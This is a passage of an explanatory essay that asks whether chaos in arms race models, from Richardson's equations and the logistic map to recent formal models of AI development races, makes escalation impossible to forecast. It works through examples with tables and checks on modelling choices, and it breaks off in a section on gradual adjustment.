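# Whether chaos in simple race models undermines forecasts of AI escalation

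## Chaos, race models and the case against forecasting

In an arms race, each side builds up because the other does. A race model is a set of equations that calculates the rivals' efforts a little later from their present efforts, such as weapons, spending or the capability of their AI systems. Researchers have written such models for armies since the First World War, and more recently for companies and states that compete over artificial intelligence. A forecaster can use one to judge whether a competition will escalate or settle down. Escalation may mean a sustained rise in the intensity of the race or the crossing of a stated danger line, and the two need separate forecasts.

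Some race models are chaotic. Two runs of the same equations from almost the same starting point soon lead to quite different outcomes, even though the equations contain no randomness. If competition over AI behaves like that, forecasting escalation looks hopeless, since nobody can measure the present state of the race exactly. The same reasoning is sound for weather. Heninger and Johnson (2023) observe in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that after about ten days, weather simulations do worse than a guess based on local historical records.

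### Richardson's equations

The founder of arms race modelling was also a pioneer of weather forecasting. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and pacifist, began to write the causes of war as equations while serving in the Friends Ambulance Unit during the First World War, as Smith (2020) recounts in *Lewis Fry Richardson: His Intellectual Legacy and Influence in the Social Sciences*. For two countries with arms levels x and y, the equations are:

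dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two countries' arms levels change. Each country adds arms in proportion to what the other has (the reaction terms k and l) and cuts back in proportion to what it already has (the restraint terms a and b, which Richardson put down to fatigue and expense). The constants g and h represent standing grievances, or goodwill if they are negative. Richardson meant the equations to describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

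A steady state is a pair of levels at which both speeds are zero, so countries that reach it stay there. It is stable if small disturbances die out. In these equations, that happens when ab, the product of the restraint terms, is greater than kl, the product of the reaction terms.

Tracing one disturbance through both countries shows why the products kl and ab matter. If the first country permanently adds one unit of arms, the second eventually adds l/b units, the level at which its own restraint balances the new threat. The first then eventually adds k/a units for each unit the second added, so a full round multiplies the disturbance by kl/ab. If this factor is below one, the rounds shrink and the race settles, but if it is above one, they keep growing. With a = b = 1, g = h = 1 and time in years, setting k = l = 0.5 gives a factor of 0.25, and both countries settle at an arms level of 2.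 Setting k = l = 1.5 gives a factor of 2.25, and both countries' arms grow without limit.

Because these equations are linear, their solutions can only settle or run away, except when the products are exactly equal. Effects are proportional to causes, so a country pair twice as far from the steady state moves twice as fast. Whatever happens close to the steady state therefore happens at every distance from it, at the same percentage rate, and a small disturbance that grows will keep growing without limit. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* add that, with positive reaction and restraint terms, both growth rates in the solution are real numbers, which rules out even a regular oscillation.

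Richardson tested his own model on a runaway arms race. The combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary rose from £199.2 million in 1909 to £289.0 million in 1913. Treating the two alliances as equals, Richardson found that the total grew each year by about 0.73 times its excess over £195 million. That excess was some £4 million in 1909 and £94 million four years later. The fit is very good, but it uses only four data points. Smith also warns that budgets can grow exponentially for purely domestic reasons.

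Later modellers have added things that Richardson left out, most obviously delay. In *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, Faria and Martynyuk (2026) have both sides act on old information, because intelligence work, parliamentary debate and factory building all take time. They prove that a long enough delay makes a steady state unstable even when restraint outweighs reaction. For the settling example above (k = l = 0.5), their formula gives a limit of about 1.05 years. With a six-month delay the two countries still settle, but with a two-year delay they overshoot, correct too late, and swing ever more widely.

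A linear model with a delay can thus oscillate, but its swings still either die away or grow for ever. A nonlinear term can sustain the swings and keep them bounded. Suppose the cost of racing rises steeply as a country nears the limit of what it can afford. A race may then grow explosively while it is small but slow as it gets larger. If the steady state is unstable, the race keeps fluctuating below that limit, either in a repeating cycle or in a pattern that never repeats.

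### The example map

A single equation is enough to show this. Suppose that two rivals are alike, so that one number x can stand for both, and that they act in steps. Let one step be one release cycle, the time between one generation of AI models and the next. Without grievances, Richardson's equations then shrink to next x = r x, in which the race multiplies by the same factor every cycle. Now measure x from 0 (no race) to 1 (the most the rivals could conceivably sustain), and add a brake:

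next x = r x (1 − x)

Mathematicians call a rule that computes the next period's state from the present one a map. This one is the logistic map. *Simple Mathematical Models with Very Complicated Dynamics* (May, 1976) made it famous by showing that such a small deterministic equation can come to rest, cycle, or fluctuate in a way that looks random. It is called the example map below.

Each of the equation's three factors has a meaning for an AI race. The first, r, is the reaction strength, or how strongly the current race drives further escalation. The second, x, is the current intensity; a more intense race gives competitors more to respond to. The third, 1 − x, is the room left to escalate, whether in money, chips, electricity, staff or political patience. It is close to 1 in a quiet race, so each cycle multiplies the intensity by nearly r, but it shrinks towards 0 as the race nears its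 ceiling, which makes the intensity fall sharply in the next cycle. Because x(1 − x) is never more than a quarter, any r from 0 to 4 keeps the intensity between 0 and 1. Nothing in the equation comes from data on AI companies, but it is useful because a reader can check every number with a pocket calculator.

One analyst runs the equation with r = 4 from an estimated starting intensity of 0.3000. A second analyst runs the same equation from an estimate of 0.3001, a difference of one part in three thousand.

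| Release cycle | Run from 0.3000 | Run from 0.3001 | Gap (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3000 | 0.3001 | 0.00010 |
| 1 | 0.8400 | 0.8402 | 0.00016 |
| 2 | 0.5376 | 0.5372 | 0.00044 |
| 3 | 0.9943 | 0.9945 | 0.00013 |
| 4 | 0.0225 | 0.0220 | 0.00051 |
| 6 | 0.3208 | 0.3143 | 0.00650 |
| 8 | 0.4476 | 0.4755 | 0.02784 |
| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.0096 | 0.03381 |
| 12 | 0.5542 | 0.1465 | 0.40766 |

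For six cycles the two analysts would agree about everything of practical interest. By the twelfth they have nothing in common. If the danger line lay at 0.5, and a minister asked whether the race would stand above it in cycle 12, one would answer yes and the other no. (The minister might also ask whether any real industry falls from 0.99 to 0.02 in one product generation. That is a fair question, and it concerns the model rather than the arithmetic.)

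The gap does not grow at every step. Each cycle multiplies a small gap by the size of r (1 − 2x), which is 1.6 when x is 0.3 but only about 0.3 when x is 0.5376, so the runs move closer together between cycles 2 and 3. At 0.9943 the multiplier is almost 4, and they separate again. After twelve cycles the gap is about 4,077 times its original size, close to the 4,096 times that twelve doublings would produce, so on average it doubled about once per release cycle.

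The Lyapunov exponent expresses that average as a rate. It is the long-run mean of the natural logarithm of the multipliers, for gaps small enough that the multiplier rule holds. A doubling per step gives ln 2, or about 0.693, which is the exact value for nearly all starting points of the example map at r = 4. The twelve-step estimate came so close by luck, and another starting point would have given a rougher one. Small differences grow on average when the exponent is positive and shrink when it is negative, as in the same map at r = 2, where both runs arrive at 0.5 within four cycles.

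Chaos is bounded, never-repeating behaviour of a deterministic model in which small differences grow exponentially. Growing differences alone are not enough. In the rule next x = 2x, which puts no limit on x, the gap between two runs also doubles at every step, and the exponent is the same 0.693. That race is still easy to forecast, because both runs rise forever and stay in the same proportion to each other. When the runs cannot leave the interval from 0 to 1, the difference between them grows until one run can be high while the other is low.

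### The argument in premises

With these definitions the case against forecasting takes five lines:

1. Competition among AI developers and states follows a nonlinear race model.
2. That model is chaotic.
3. In a chaotic model, small errors in the starting point grow exponentially.
4. Nobody knows the starting point exactly.
5. Therefore nobody can forecast whether the race will escalate.

The third line is true by definition. The fourth is hard to deny, because companies keep their best systems and much of their spending secret, and even with full access it is not obvious what one would measure to get "race intensity" to four decimal places. So the argument depends on the first two lines and on whether the conclusion follows. The two-run table gives some reason to doubt that it does, because it shows a chaotic model in which a forecast five cycles ahead is excellent. The conclusion also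 omits a date, the kind of escalation it covers, and whether a forecast has to be a single path.

### Who has argued what

The physicist Alvin Saperstein brought chaos into the study of arms races with a 1984 article in *Nature*, which used a two-country model related to the example map. Saperstein wrote that "prediction is impossible" in the chaotic regime (a regime is a kind of long-run behaviour, such as settling, cycling or chaos). Faber and Koppelaar (1995) quote this passage in *Chaos theory and social science* and add that the article left open how well the model matches real arms races.

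Two years later, Saperstein (1986) addressed a broader argument to policy makers, who in Saperstein's view were relying more and more on quantitative models for questions of war and peace. *Chaos and Determinism* argues that being mathematical does not make a model predictive, since the same nonlinear model can have both predictable and chaotic regimes. It then postulates that peace is to war as predictable motion is to chaos. A crisis may therefore slip into war inadvertently, much as the air over a wing becomes turbulent when an aircraft stalls. Saperstein advised policy makers to stay away from the transition and to distrust anyone who claims to be able to control an escalation.

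This position is narrower than line 5. It warns of unpredictability in one regime and recommends staying out of it, which presupposes that somebody can tell roughly where the regime begins. The later *Chaos As A Tool for Exploring Questions of International Security* (Saperstein, 1994) relies on this assumption even more. It compares simple models of two-power and many-power worlds, or of democracies and autocracies, by the range of settings over which each remains stable, and takes a wider range to mean a less war-prone world. Saperstein concedes that the models have no empirical foundation, and the link from chaos to war remains a postulate throughout. But Saperstein, who did the most to tie arms races to chaos, is still making a kind of forecast by ranking worlds by how prone they are to war.

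The more sweeping claim, that chaos limits prediction by anyone whatever, reached the AI debate in 2023 through the research group AI Impacts. Heninger and Johnson argue that a superintelligence, however much computing power it had, could not reliably predict a chaotic system beyond a short period, because some uncertainty about the present always remains and the system amplifies it. Heninger worked the point out for pinball in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023), and *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* replies that such limits would not stop a machine from outwitting people. *Dual Computational Horizons* (2025) gives a more formal version, in which a positive Lyapunov exponent leaves any algorithmic agent with a finite prediction horizon. Heninger and Johnson attach a qualification that matters a good deal for races: in the simpler chaotic systems the statistics of the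 motion stay predictable after the motion itself does not. (In messier ones the statistics may drift unpredictably too.)

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies chaos theory to how far machines could surpass human skill, to the emulation of brains and to the manipulation of people. These questions concern what an AI system could foresee, not how the competition between developers to build one would unfold.

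As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published the full argument, for AI races in particular, that chaos in a race model makes escalation impossible to forecast. *Toward a new AI winter?* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) comes closest, applying to AI a model that produces chaotic booms and busts. But the model describes technologies that reinforce one another's growth, not rivals who respond to each other's moves, and the outcome it examines is a slump in the field.

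Laird (2026), in *From Crisis Management to Chaos Management*, uses "chaos" more loosely, without an equation or a Lyapunov exponent. Laird argues that AI is ending the era in which strategists could rely on known actors and calculable ladders of escalation. "Chaos management" means operating when one cannot project even the basic parameters of the competition into the near future, which may be a fair description of what planners face. The essay *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* also treats uncertainty about AI competition as lasting, and traces it to secret research and to new algorithms that upset predictions based on hardware. If that is right, these causes would make forecasting hard even if every race model were stable.

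Recent formal models of AI races mostly behave like Richardson's equations. In the cybersecurity race of *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), attackers and defenders who invest in AI converge on the same steady state from any starting point, provided that only one equilibrium exists. If the model moves in discrete steps, they must also be small enough to prevent overshooting. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models a race between offensive and defensive capability with a boundary that separates containment from runaway. Two nearly identical starting points on opposite sides of such a boundary will diverge, as in the table. Everywhere else a small error stays harmless, so the forecaster's task is to find out which side of the boundary the race is on.

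The premise that AI development is a race is itself open to dispute. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) finds that existing models concentrate on arms races and winner-takes-all contests. It points out that AI development need not follow either pattern where institutions and markets favour cooperation, such as joint safety testing or agreements to share extraordinary profits.

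### Where each check bites

Anyone making the argument against forecasting AI races therefore has to assemble it from work done for other purposes, and each premise needs its own test. The premise that the model is chaotic comes first, because anyone with the equations and parameter values can check it. The example map, for instance, is chaotic at r = 4 but not at r = 2. A model's chaos may also result from its author's modelling choices, especially the use of discrete steps, so a second test of this premise is to change those choices while keeping the rivals the same. The argument's first premise, that real rivals behave as the equations require, is worth testing only after that.

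The remaining checks concern the word "therefore". The rate of exponential error growth determines the forecast horizon, which is the number of release cycles before the initial error makes a forecast useless. The argument does not apply to decisions within that horizon. Beyond it, the argument assumes that forecasting escalation requires predicting the exact path, which can be tested by looking for predictions about regimes that hold on every path. It also assumes that if the path cannot be predicted, the odds cannot be estimated either. An ensemble, which is many runs from slightly different starting points, settings or equations, shows how far this is true. It also brings in a danger that the fourth premise omits, which is that the equations themselves may be wrong. The last check concerns a tempting further step after line 5, that nobody can prepare for what nobody can forecast. A policy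 maker can test this by comparing decisions across a range of plausible futures, with or without probabilities attached.

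## Check whether the race model is chaotic, and for which settings

Calling a race model chaotic means little without saying for which settings. To check, one finds the steady states, computes the slope of the map at each, varies the settings, and computes the Lyapunov exponent wherever the race does not settle. A spreadsheet is enough for the example map.

### Four steps on the example map

A steady state of the example map satisfies x = r x (1 − x). One solution is x = 0, which means there is no race. Dividing both sides by x gives the other, x = 1 − 1/r, which is a possible intensity only if r is above 1.

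The slope of the example map is r (1 − 2x), the multiplier that made the two analysts' runs diverge. It equals r at the steady state x = 0 and 2 − r at the steady state x = 1 − 1/r. Disturbances to a steady state die out if the slope there is between −1 and 1. If the slope is negative, the race overshoots, so a slightly too intense cycle is followed by a slightly too quiet one. At r = 2.8, the second steady state is 0.643 and the slope there is −0.8. A race that starts 0.010 too high is about 0.008 too low a cycle later, then about 0.006 too high, and soon indistinguishable from the steady state.

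When r is below 1, the slope at zero is less than 1 and every race dies out. Between 1 and 3, the race settles at 1 − 1/r, and May notes that it does so from every starting point between 0 and 1. Above 3, the slope at that point is steeper than −1, so each overshoot is larger than the one before and the race cannot settle there. The brake still keeps the race from growing without limit. At r = 3.2, it ends up alternating between intensities of 0.799 and 0.513.

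The stability of such a cycle depends on the product of the slopes at its two points. At r = 3.2 the slopes are −1.917 and −0.083, and their product is 0.16, so a disturbance shrinks to about a sixth of its size in each round of the cycle. As r rises the product falls, and it reaches −1 at about r = 3.449. There a four-step cycle replaces the two-step one, followed by cycles of eight and then sixteen steps, each over a narrower range of r than the last. The doublings are complete at r = 3.5700, beyond which chaos is possible.

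Chaos is not certain above r = 3.57, because there are windows in which the map returns to a regular cycle. The widest opens at 3.8284 with a three-step cycle, and the cycles that develop from it last until 3.8495. Only the Lyapunov exponent distinguishes a window from chaos. Estimating it involves running the map for a few hundred steps, discarding them so that the starting point no longer matters, and then averaging the natural logarithm of the absolute value of r (1 − 2x) over several thousand more.

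| r | Steady state | Slope there | Long-run behaviour | Lyapunov exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | Dies out | −0.22 |
| 2.8 | 0.643 | −0.8 | Settles | −0.22 |
| 3.2 | 0.688 | −1.2 | Alternates between 0.513 and 0.799 | −0.92 |
| 3.5 | 0.714 | −1.5 | Four-step cycle | −0.87 |
| 3.7 | 0.730 | −1.7 | Chaos | about 0.35 |
| 3.83 | 0.739 | −1.83 | Three-step cycle: 0.156, 0.505, 0.957 | −0.37 |
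| 4 | 0.750 | −2 | Chaos | 0.69 |

At r = 4 we can find the exponent without a computer. If we write the intensity as the square of the sine of an angle, the double-angle formula shows that each release cycle doubles the angle. An intensity of 0.3 corresponds to 33.2 degrees. Doubling that gives 66.4 degrees, or 0.84, and doubling again gives 132.8 degrees, or 0.5376, as in the two analysts' table. Each release cycle also doubles any error in the angle, so the exponent is ln 2 and no repeating cycle at r = 4 can be stable.

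May stresses that the pattern of doublings appears in most maps with a single hump of adjustable steepness, but the thresholds differ from map to map. In the population model next x = x exp[r (1 − x)], the steady state becomes unstable at r = 2 and chaos begins at 2.6924. A setting of 3 is deep in the chaotic range of that model but only at the edge of cycling in the example map, so an analyst cannot assume that a chaos threshold of 3.57 in one race model holds in another.

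### The chaotic arms race models

Saperstein's 1984 model is the example map with a second country added. Let x and y be the shares of their resources, from 0 to 1, that two countries spend on defence. Each country sets its next share in response to the other's present one:

next x = 4a y (1 − y)

next y = 4b x (1 − x)

The coefficients a and b lie between 0 and 1. The factors in brackets make the model nonlinear, so that a country spends more in response to a moderately armed rival and less in response to a very heavily armed one. If the two countries are identical, the two equations reduce to the example map with r = 4a. The thresholds that Faber and Koppelaar quote from Saperstein are therefore the example map's thresholds divided by four: 0.75 for the two-step cycle, 0.862 for longer cycles and 0.892 for chaos. At 0.892 the steady state is about 0.72, so two equal countries would have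 to devote about 70 per cent of their resources to arms before this model turned chaotic, a very large share even in wartime.

Saperstein fitted the equations to the years before the Second World War, with France, Britain and the Soviet Union on one side and Germany and Italy on the other. This gave six pairs of rivals and twelve equations, ten of which fell in the stable range. The Soviet response to Italy fell in the range of the two-step cycle, and the Soviet response to Germany fell in the chaotic range. Faber and Koppelaar object that each estimate rests on only two observations, so its reliability is close to nil. The chaotic range is also narrow, running from 0.892 to 1, so a 12 per cent error in the figure for Soviet spending would be enough to move the estimate from one end to the other.

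Also, one country's coefficient does not determine how a pair behaves. As in Richardson's equations, stability depends on a product, here the product of the two countries' slopes. Suppose a is 0.9, which would produce chaos if both countries had it, and b is 0.3. The pair then has a steady state at x = 0.688 and y = 0.257, where the slopes are 1.75 and −0.45. Their product is −0.79, so the race settles. In Saperstein's data, the German response to the Soviet Union was among the ten stable equations, so testing the pair as a whole might overturn the one finding of chaos.

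The later models add realism in different places. *Chaos in the international arms race* (Grossmann and Mayer-Kress, 1989) keeps Saperstein's framework but refines the definitions of its variables. Faber and Koppelaar report that, in Grossmann and Mayer-Kress's simulations, the change from settling to chaos is much sharper than in the one-variable map and happens at lower coefficients. Grossmann and Mayer-Kress left open how well their equations match real arms races.

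Hill (1992), in *Deterministic Quasi-Periodic Behavior of An Arms Race Model*, answered standard objections to linear models with three models of increasing complexity, and described the behaviour of nations in the last of them as chaotic. The title, however, uses the term "quasi-periodic", which means something different. Quasi-periodic motion combines two rhythms that never come exactly back into step, so it never repeats. On a graph it can look as irregular as chaos, but two runs that start close together stay close, and the Lyapunov exponent is zero. A forecaster can therefore follow such a race for a very long time. Neither an irregular graph nor the word "chaotic" in an abstract is enough to establish chaos. Hill concluded that with large settings, decision makers may find it hard to diagnose, manage or control the race.

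In 1998, Masaki Tomochi and Mitsuo Kono extended Richardson's equations to include enmity, which promotes armament; deterrence, which restrains it; and a tendency to act irrationally when one side's arsenal is much larger than the other's (Physics World, *Chaos and the arms race*, 1998). Slow responses to a crisis made their model more chaotic, which fits the effect of delay in Richardson's own equations.

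Some nonlinear maps with discrete steps are not chaotic at any setting. Hou and Cheng (2012) analysed a two-nation arms race in which the response jumps between constant values at a threshold. Whatever the threshold, every race from positive starting levels ends at a fixed point or in a two-step cycle. They took this to mean that rivals with devastating weapons can reach a "terror equilibrium" and avoid an escalating race.

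### Evenly matched rivals and small interventions

*Complex dynamics and control of arms race* (Behrens, Feichtinger and Prskawetz, 1997) has the most useful result in this literature for someone checking an AI race model. It studies a discrete-time Richardson-type model in which two nations follow different, nonlinear armament strategies. Complicated dynamics occur in the model only if neither nation has an advantage in both its level of armament and its capacity to keep up the spending. The paper also computes Lyapunov exponents, which support the existence of chaos.

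The lopsided pair with coefficients 0.9 and 0.3 suggests why imbalance can calm a race. The strongly reacting country overshoots, but its rival responds so weakly that little of the overshoot comes back. If both countries reacted strongly, it would come back magnified. This is only an analogy, since reaction strength is not the same as an advantage in arms or money. In Tomochi and Kono's model, a large difference between arsenals encourages irrational action, so inequality does not always calm a race.

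Still, the condition gives analysts a quick way to check any model in the Behrens family. If one competitor leads both in capability and in the means to keep paying for it, the analyst can expect simple dynamics. If one developer has better systems and the other has more money, chaos is possible, but the condition is necessary and not sufficient, so the analyst has to compute the exponent.

Behrens and colleagues also showed that very small changes to one setting can steady a chaotic race. They used a method devised by the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke. A chaotic race repeatedly comes close to steady states but cannot stay in them. When the race nears one, the method is to adjust that setting just enough to make the next step land on it.

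In the example map at r = 4, the steady state is 0.75. Suppose the intensity is 0.74. Without intervention, the race would move to 0.770, 0.709, 0.825, 0.578 and 0.976, then fall to 0.095 in the sixth cycle. If the rivals instead agreed to cut the reaction strength by 2.5 per cent, to 3.898, for a single cycle, the next intensity would be 0.750. The steady state is still unstable, so any remaining error doubles and somebody has to correct it again in the next cycle. But correcting an error of 0.001 requires changing the reaction strength by only about 0.3 per cent.

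So a race can be impossible to forecast far ahead and still be easy to steer, at least in theory, because the sensitivity that ruins long forecasts also lets a small intervention have a large effect. But the controller has to measure the intensity accurately in every cycle, which is impossible according to the case against forecasting. The controller also has to wait until the race comes close to its steady state. At r = 4, the race comes within 0.01 of that state about once in 68 cycles on average, or once in 34 years if there are two release cycles a year. A controller willing to act at a distance of 0.05 would wait about 14 cycles, but might have to change the reaction strength by a sixth.

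Pentek, Kadtke and colleagues (1997), in *Control Mechanisms for a Nonlinear Model of International Relations*, tried the same method on a race between several nations. In their model a nation's military capability x changes as follows:

next x = x + (M − x) [k (m − x) + T]

Here M and m are the highest and lowest levels the nation can sustain, k is the strength of its internal pull towards m, and T is the combined pressure from other nations, with rivals counted as positive and allies as negative. The factor M − x makes the equation nonlinear and slows any build-up near M. If T is constant, the nation's unused capacity, M − x, follows the example map after a change of scale, with r = 1 + k (M − m) − T.

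That makes it possible to check one of their cases by hand. In a world of two democracies and two totalitarian states, the stronger democracy has k = 2, M = 2 and m = 0.5. On its own, it would have r = 4. At the four nations' equilibrium levels, the other three exert a combined pressure of about 0.16, which lowers r to 3.84. This is inside the window of regular cycles between 3.8284 and 3.8495. As expected, that nation's capability in the simulation swings chaotically at first and then settles into a regular oscillation.

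Pentek and colleagues steadied the model with small changes to the coefficient that links the two democracies. They presented the method as short-term crisis management, noting that the model may stop being valid after a while and that, with few exceptions, the method cannot control a nation already at its maximum. They also noted that the same techniques can destabilise a rival.

### From "chaotic" to "war"

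Most of these authors also follow Saperstein in linking chaos to war. Behrens and colleagues write that transitions to chaos can be identified with transitions to war, and Pentek and colleagues write that chaotic or rapidly oscillating capabilities may be interpreted as a transition to war or insurgency. Hill more cautiously suggests that war might break out without an exponential build-up, since unpredictability is sometimes associated with war.

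The equations don't support this step, because they give only levels of arms or spending and include no decision to fight. Chaos also doesn't coincide with high intensity. With a danger line at 0.5, the stable race at r = 2.8 settles above the line, at 0.643, while the chaotic race at r = 4 spends about half its time below it. Chaos is bounded by definition, so a race that keeps rising without limit can't be chaotic.

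The historical evidence also gives little support to the idea that chaotic arms races are more likely to end in war. The build-up before 1914 ended in a world war, although Richardson fitted it with a linear equation, which cannot produce chaos. Saperstein's estimates put ten of twelve relationships in the stable regime just before the Second World War. Every race in his sample ended in war, so the sample could not show whether chaotic races do so more often than stable ones. Faber and Koppelaar point out that Saperstein never made this comparison, which is necessary to test the theory.

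Faber and Koppelaar also questioned whether arms races of any kind make war more likely. One study of serious disputes between powerful nations from 1820 to 1965 found that they do. A re-examination two years later found, if anything, the opposite, and the same researchers then found better evidence for shifts in relative power as a cause of war. Faber and Koppelaar therefore considered the question undecided, even without taking chaos into account.

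Leaders who cannot anticipate a rival's next move may misjudge it and blunder into a conflict. This conjecture is plausible, but the same uncertainty might make them more careful. Testing it would take evidence about how governments decide, which a Lyapunov exponent does not provide. Showing that a model of an AI race is chaotic therefore does not show that it escalates. That requires a separate check of whether the intensity keeps rising or crosses the stated line.

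### Formal models of AI races

No formal model of an AI race published by December 2026 appears to report chaos in the rivals' own behaviour. Anyone who claims that AI competition is chaotic therefore has to provide a model and the settings for which the claim holds. The lack of reported chaos is only weak evidence that such races are orderly, since hardly any of the modellers were looking for it. But one can still check what a small initial difference does in each model.

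Many of the models cannot be chaotic because they do not describe change over time. In the games economists have used to study whether developers skimp on safety, each firm often makes only one decision. Such a game can show that every firm has an incentive to cut corners, but it has no trajectory from which to calculate a Lyapunov exponent.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) does model a path. It was written after Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called in September 2026 for "pacing the frontier", which means developing capabilities more slowly so that safety research can catch up. In the model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from zero (a pause) to one (racing at full speed). A safety threshold advances at a fixed speed g, between zero and one. If the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster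 that would end their profits for good, and the risk does not fall as the leader moves further above the threshold. Until a disaster happens, a firm's profit grows with its own capability, at a rate α, and shrinks with its rival's, at a smaller rate β.

The firms' behavior depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant rate of disaster that would give racing forever from the safety threshold the same value as it has under the actual risk. If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing everywhere is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by departing from it, but permanent pacing from a tie at the threshold is not. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing everywhere is not. Between these cutoffs, both are equilibria. With α = 2, β = 1 and a safety threshold that moves at half the firms' top speed (g = 0.5), the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

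Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with an effective hazard of 0.9, in the middle band. If the rival is willing to pace, a leader that slows down starts a permanently safe path. If the rival always races, slowing down brings only a temporary respite, and the leader loses its advantage. Its payoff is then 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, compared with 0.3448 for racing at once. The leader therefore races, although both firms would be better off pacing.

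None of this behavior is chaotic. Suppose a firm's starting capability differs slightly between two runs. Once both firms race, they advance at the same top speed, so the difference neither grows nor shrinks. If they pace, the firm that is behind catches up and the gap closes. A small difference has a lasting effect only near a boundary, for example where safety has fallen so far behind that the leader stops waiting for it and races forever.

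The middle band still limits forecasting, and this limit is harder to overcome than sensitivity to the starting point. Even a forecaster who knew both firms' capabilities, the safety threshold and every parameter exactly would not know whether the firms would race or pace, because both are equilibria. Evidence about what each firm expects of the other might help, but better measurement of the race cannot. Openness about internal models might also help. Fudenberg and Koh show that if new capabilities stay hidden until deployment, a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes pacing harder to sustain.

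*A Game-Theoretic Model of Global AI Development Race* (2024) simulates five countries in monthly steps. A country with near-monopoly returns raises its development level by 20 per cent a month, and one that lags behind a dominant rival raises it by 10 per cent. The other countries advance at a pace that depends on market share and investment. The United States reached domination in all ten runs, China in nine, Germany in seven, and India and Russia in none.

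An analyst could easily report chaos in this model by mistake. If a country grows by 20 per cent a month, a small difference between two runs grows at the same rate, which gives a positive exponent of about 0.18. But development only ever rises, so this is unbounded growth, like that of the rule next x = 2x, not chaos. The model also draws part of each country's investment at random, which makes the runs differ. To test for chaos, an analyst would have to use the same random numbers in both runs, so that any divergence came from the starting point alone.

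*The Adversarial Discount* and the finance model with a containment boundary show no chaos either. Roman and Bertolotti find chaotic booms and busts, but in a model without rivals.

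## Test whether the chaos comes from modelling choices

An analyst can test whether a model's chaos comes from its author's choices by changing one assumption at a time and checking whether the model is still chaotic. The example map at r = 4 rests on three assumptions worth testing: the rivals act once per release cycle, they adjust completely each time, and they are so alike that one number describes both.

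### Shorten the time step

The closest continuous-time counterpart of the example map is dx/dt = a x (1 − x), where x is the race's intensity, a is its yearly growth rate when x is small, and growth stops at x = 1. This race settles at 1 from every positive starting point, whatever the value of a. It cannot even oscillate, because intensity would have to both rise and fall through the same level, and the equation allows only one direction of change at each level.

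Now suppose that the rivals, or the analyst's computer, look at the race only every h years and hold the same speed in between. Then:

next x = x + h a x (1 − x)

Multiplying every intensity by ha/(1 + ha) turns this rule into the example map with r = 1 + ha, so the same thresholds apply to r. The race settles if ha is below 2, cycles above that, and can be chaotic only once ha reaches about 2.57. The table shows a race with a = 3 that starts at 0.1.

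| Year | Continuous time | Half-year steps (r = 2.5) | One-year steps (r = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.691 | 0.505 | 0.370 |
| 2 | 0.978 | 1.038 | 1.069 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 1.010 | 0.847 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 1.003 | 1.236 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 1.001 | 0.362 |

The half-year race overshoots a little and then settles. The one-year race is chaotic, although the growth rate and the limit are the same in all three columns.

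A yearly model does not have to be chaotic. Solving the continuous equation exactly for one-year steps gives the rule next x = 20.1x/(1 + 19.1x), which reproduces the second column and never overshoots. The chaos comes from assuming that the rivals hold their speed for a whole year, even after passing the level at which they would want to stop.

Numerical analysts call this "computational chaos". *On the reliability of computed chaotic solutions of nonlinear differential equations* (2009) uses the term for equations whose true solution is regular but whose computed solution is chaotic over some range of time steps. *Analysis of the chaos dynamics in (Xn,Xn+1) plane* steps the same kind of equation forward with a = 300 and h = 0.01, obtains the example map at r = 4, and concludes that the step size has no influence because it enters only through the map's coefficients. But those coefficients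 determine whether the map is chaotic, and 0.01 is a long step for something that grows at a rate of 300. With h = 0.001, r would be 1.3 and the race would settle smoothly.

The remedy is to keep shortening the step until the results stop changing. *A comment on "Computational periodicity as observed in a simple system"* (2007), a reply to the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, recommends this and says that researchers on chaos often dismiss the check as irrelevant. Those researchers are partly right. If the continuous model is chaotic, the remaining numerical error also grows, so two computed paths will eventually diverge however short the steps are. The analyst should therefore compare the regime and the Lyapunov exponent per year, not the individual paths.

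Thresholds need a separate check. *SIR Model with Stochastic Transmission* (2020) notes that several stepped versions of a standard epidemic model give a different condition for herd immunity from the continuous version, even with a very small step. A stepped race model could similarly misplace the boundary between containment and runaway growth, even without chaos.

### What two smooth equations cannot do

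Two numbers, one for each rival's effort, describe a race between two rivals, so the race traces a path across a plane. If time is continuous, the equations are smooth and the settings stay fixed, exactly one path runs through each point. Paths therefore cannot cross, and a path that stays within bounds cannot wander chaotically, because it would have to cross its own earlier course.

The Poincaré–Bendixson theorem, which Ivar Bendixson proved in 1901, makes this precise. If there are finitely many steady states, a bounded path must approach one of them, a repeating cycle, or a circuit made of steady states and the paths between them. None of these is chaotic, so Richardson's two equations stay free of chaos no matter what smooth brake an analyst adds.

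Anyone who reports chaos in a race between two actors should be able to say which condition of the theorem the model breaks. There are four common ways to do it:

- **Steps.** A map can jump over a path that a continuous race would have to follow, so even a single variable can be chaotic.
- **Delays.** If rivals respond to old information, their present efforts no longer determine what happens next. The recent past matters as well. As *Chaos in time delay systems, an educational review* (2019) explains, a computer needs both the present state and the state one delay ago to step such a model forward. With monthly steps and a one-year delay, it has to keep 13 values for each rival.
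- **Outside forcing.** A budget calendar or a chip supply that varies on its own schedule makes the date a third variable.
- **A third actor.** In three dimensions, paths can pass over and under each other without meeting.

Each of these makes chaos possible, but none makes it certain. Nor does the theorem rule out regular cycles or sensitivity at a boundary.

### Let the rivals adjust gradually

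In the example map, the race jumps each cycle to the level r x (1 − x), which one can read as the rivals' target. Real developers would have to hire staff, build data centres and sign chip contracts to get there. Suppose that they close only a share s of the gap in each release cycle:

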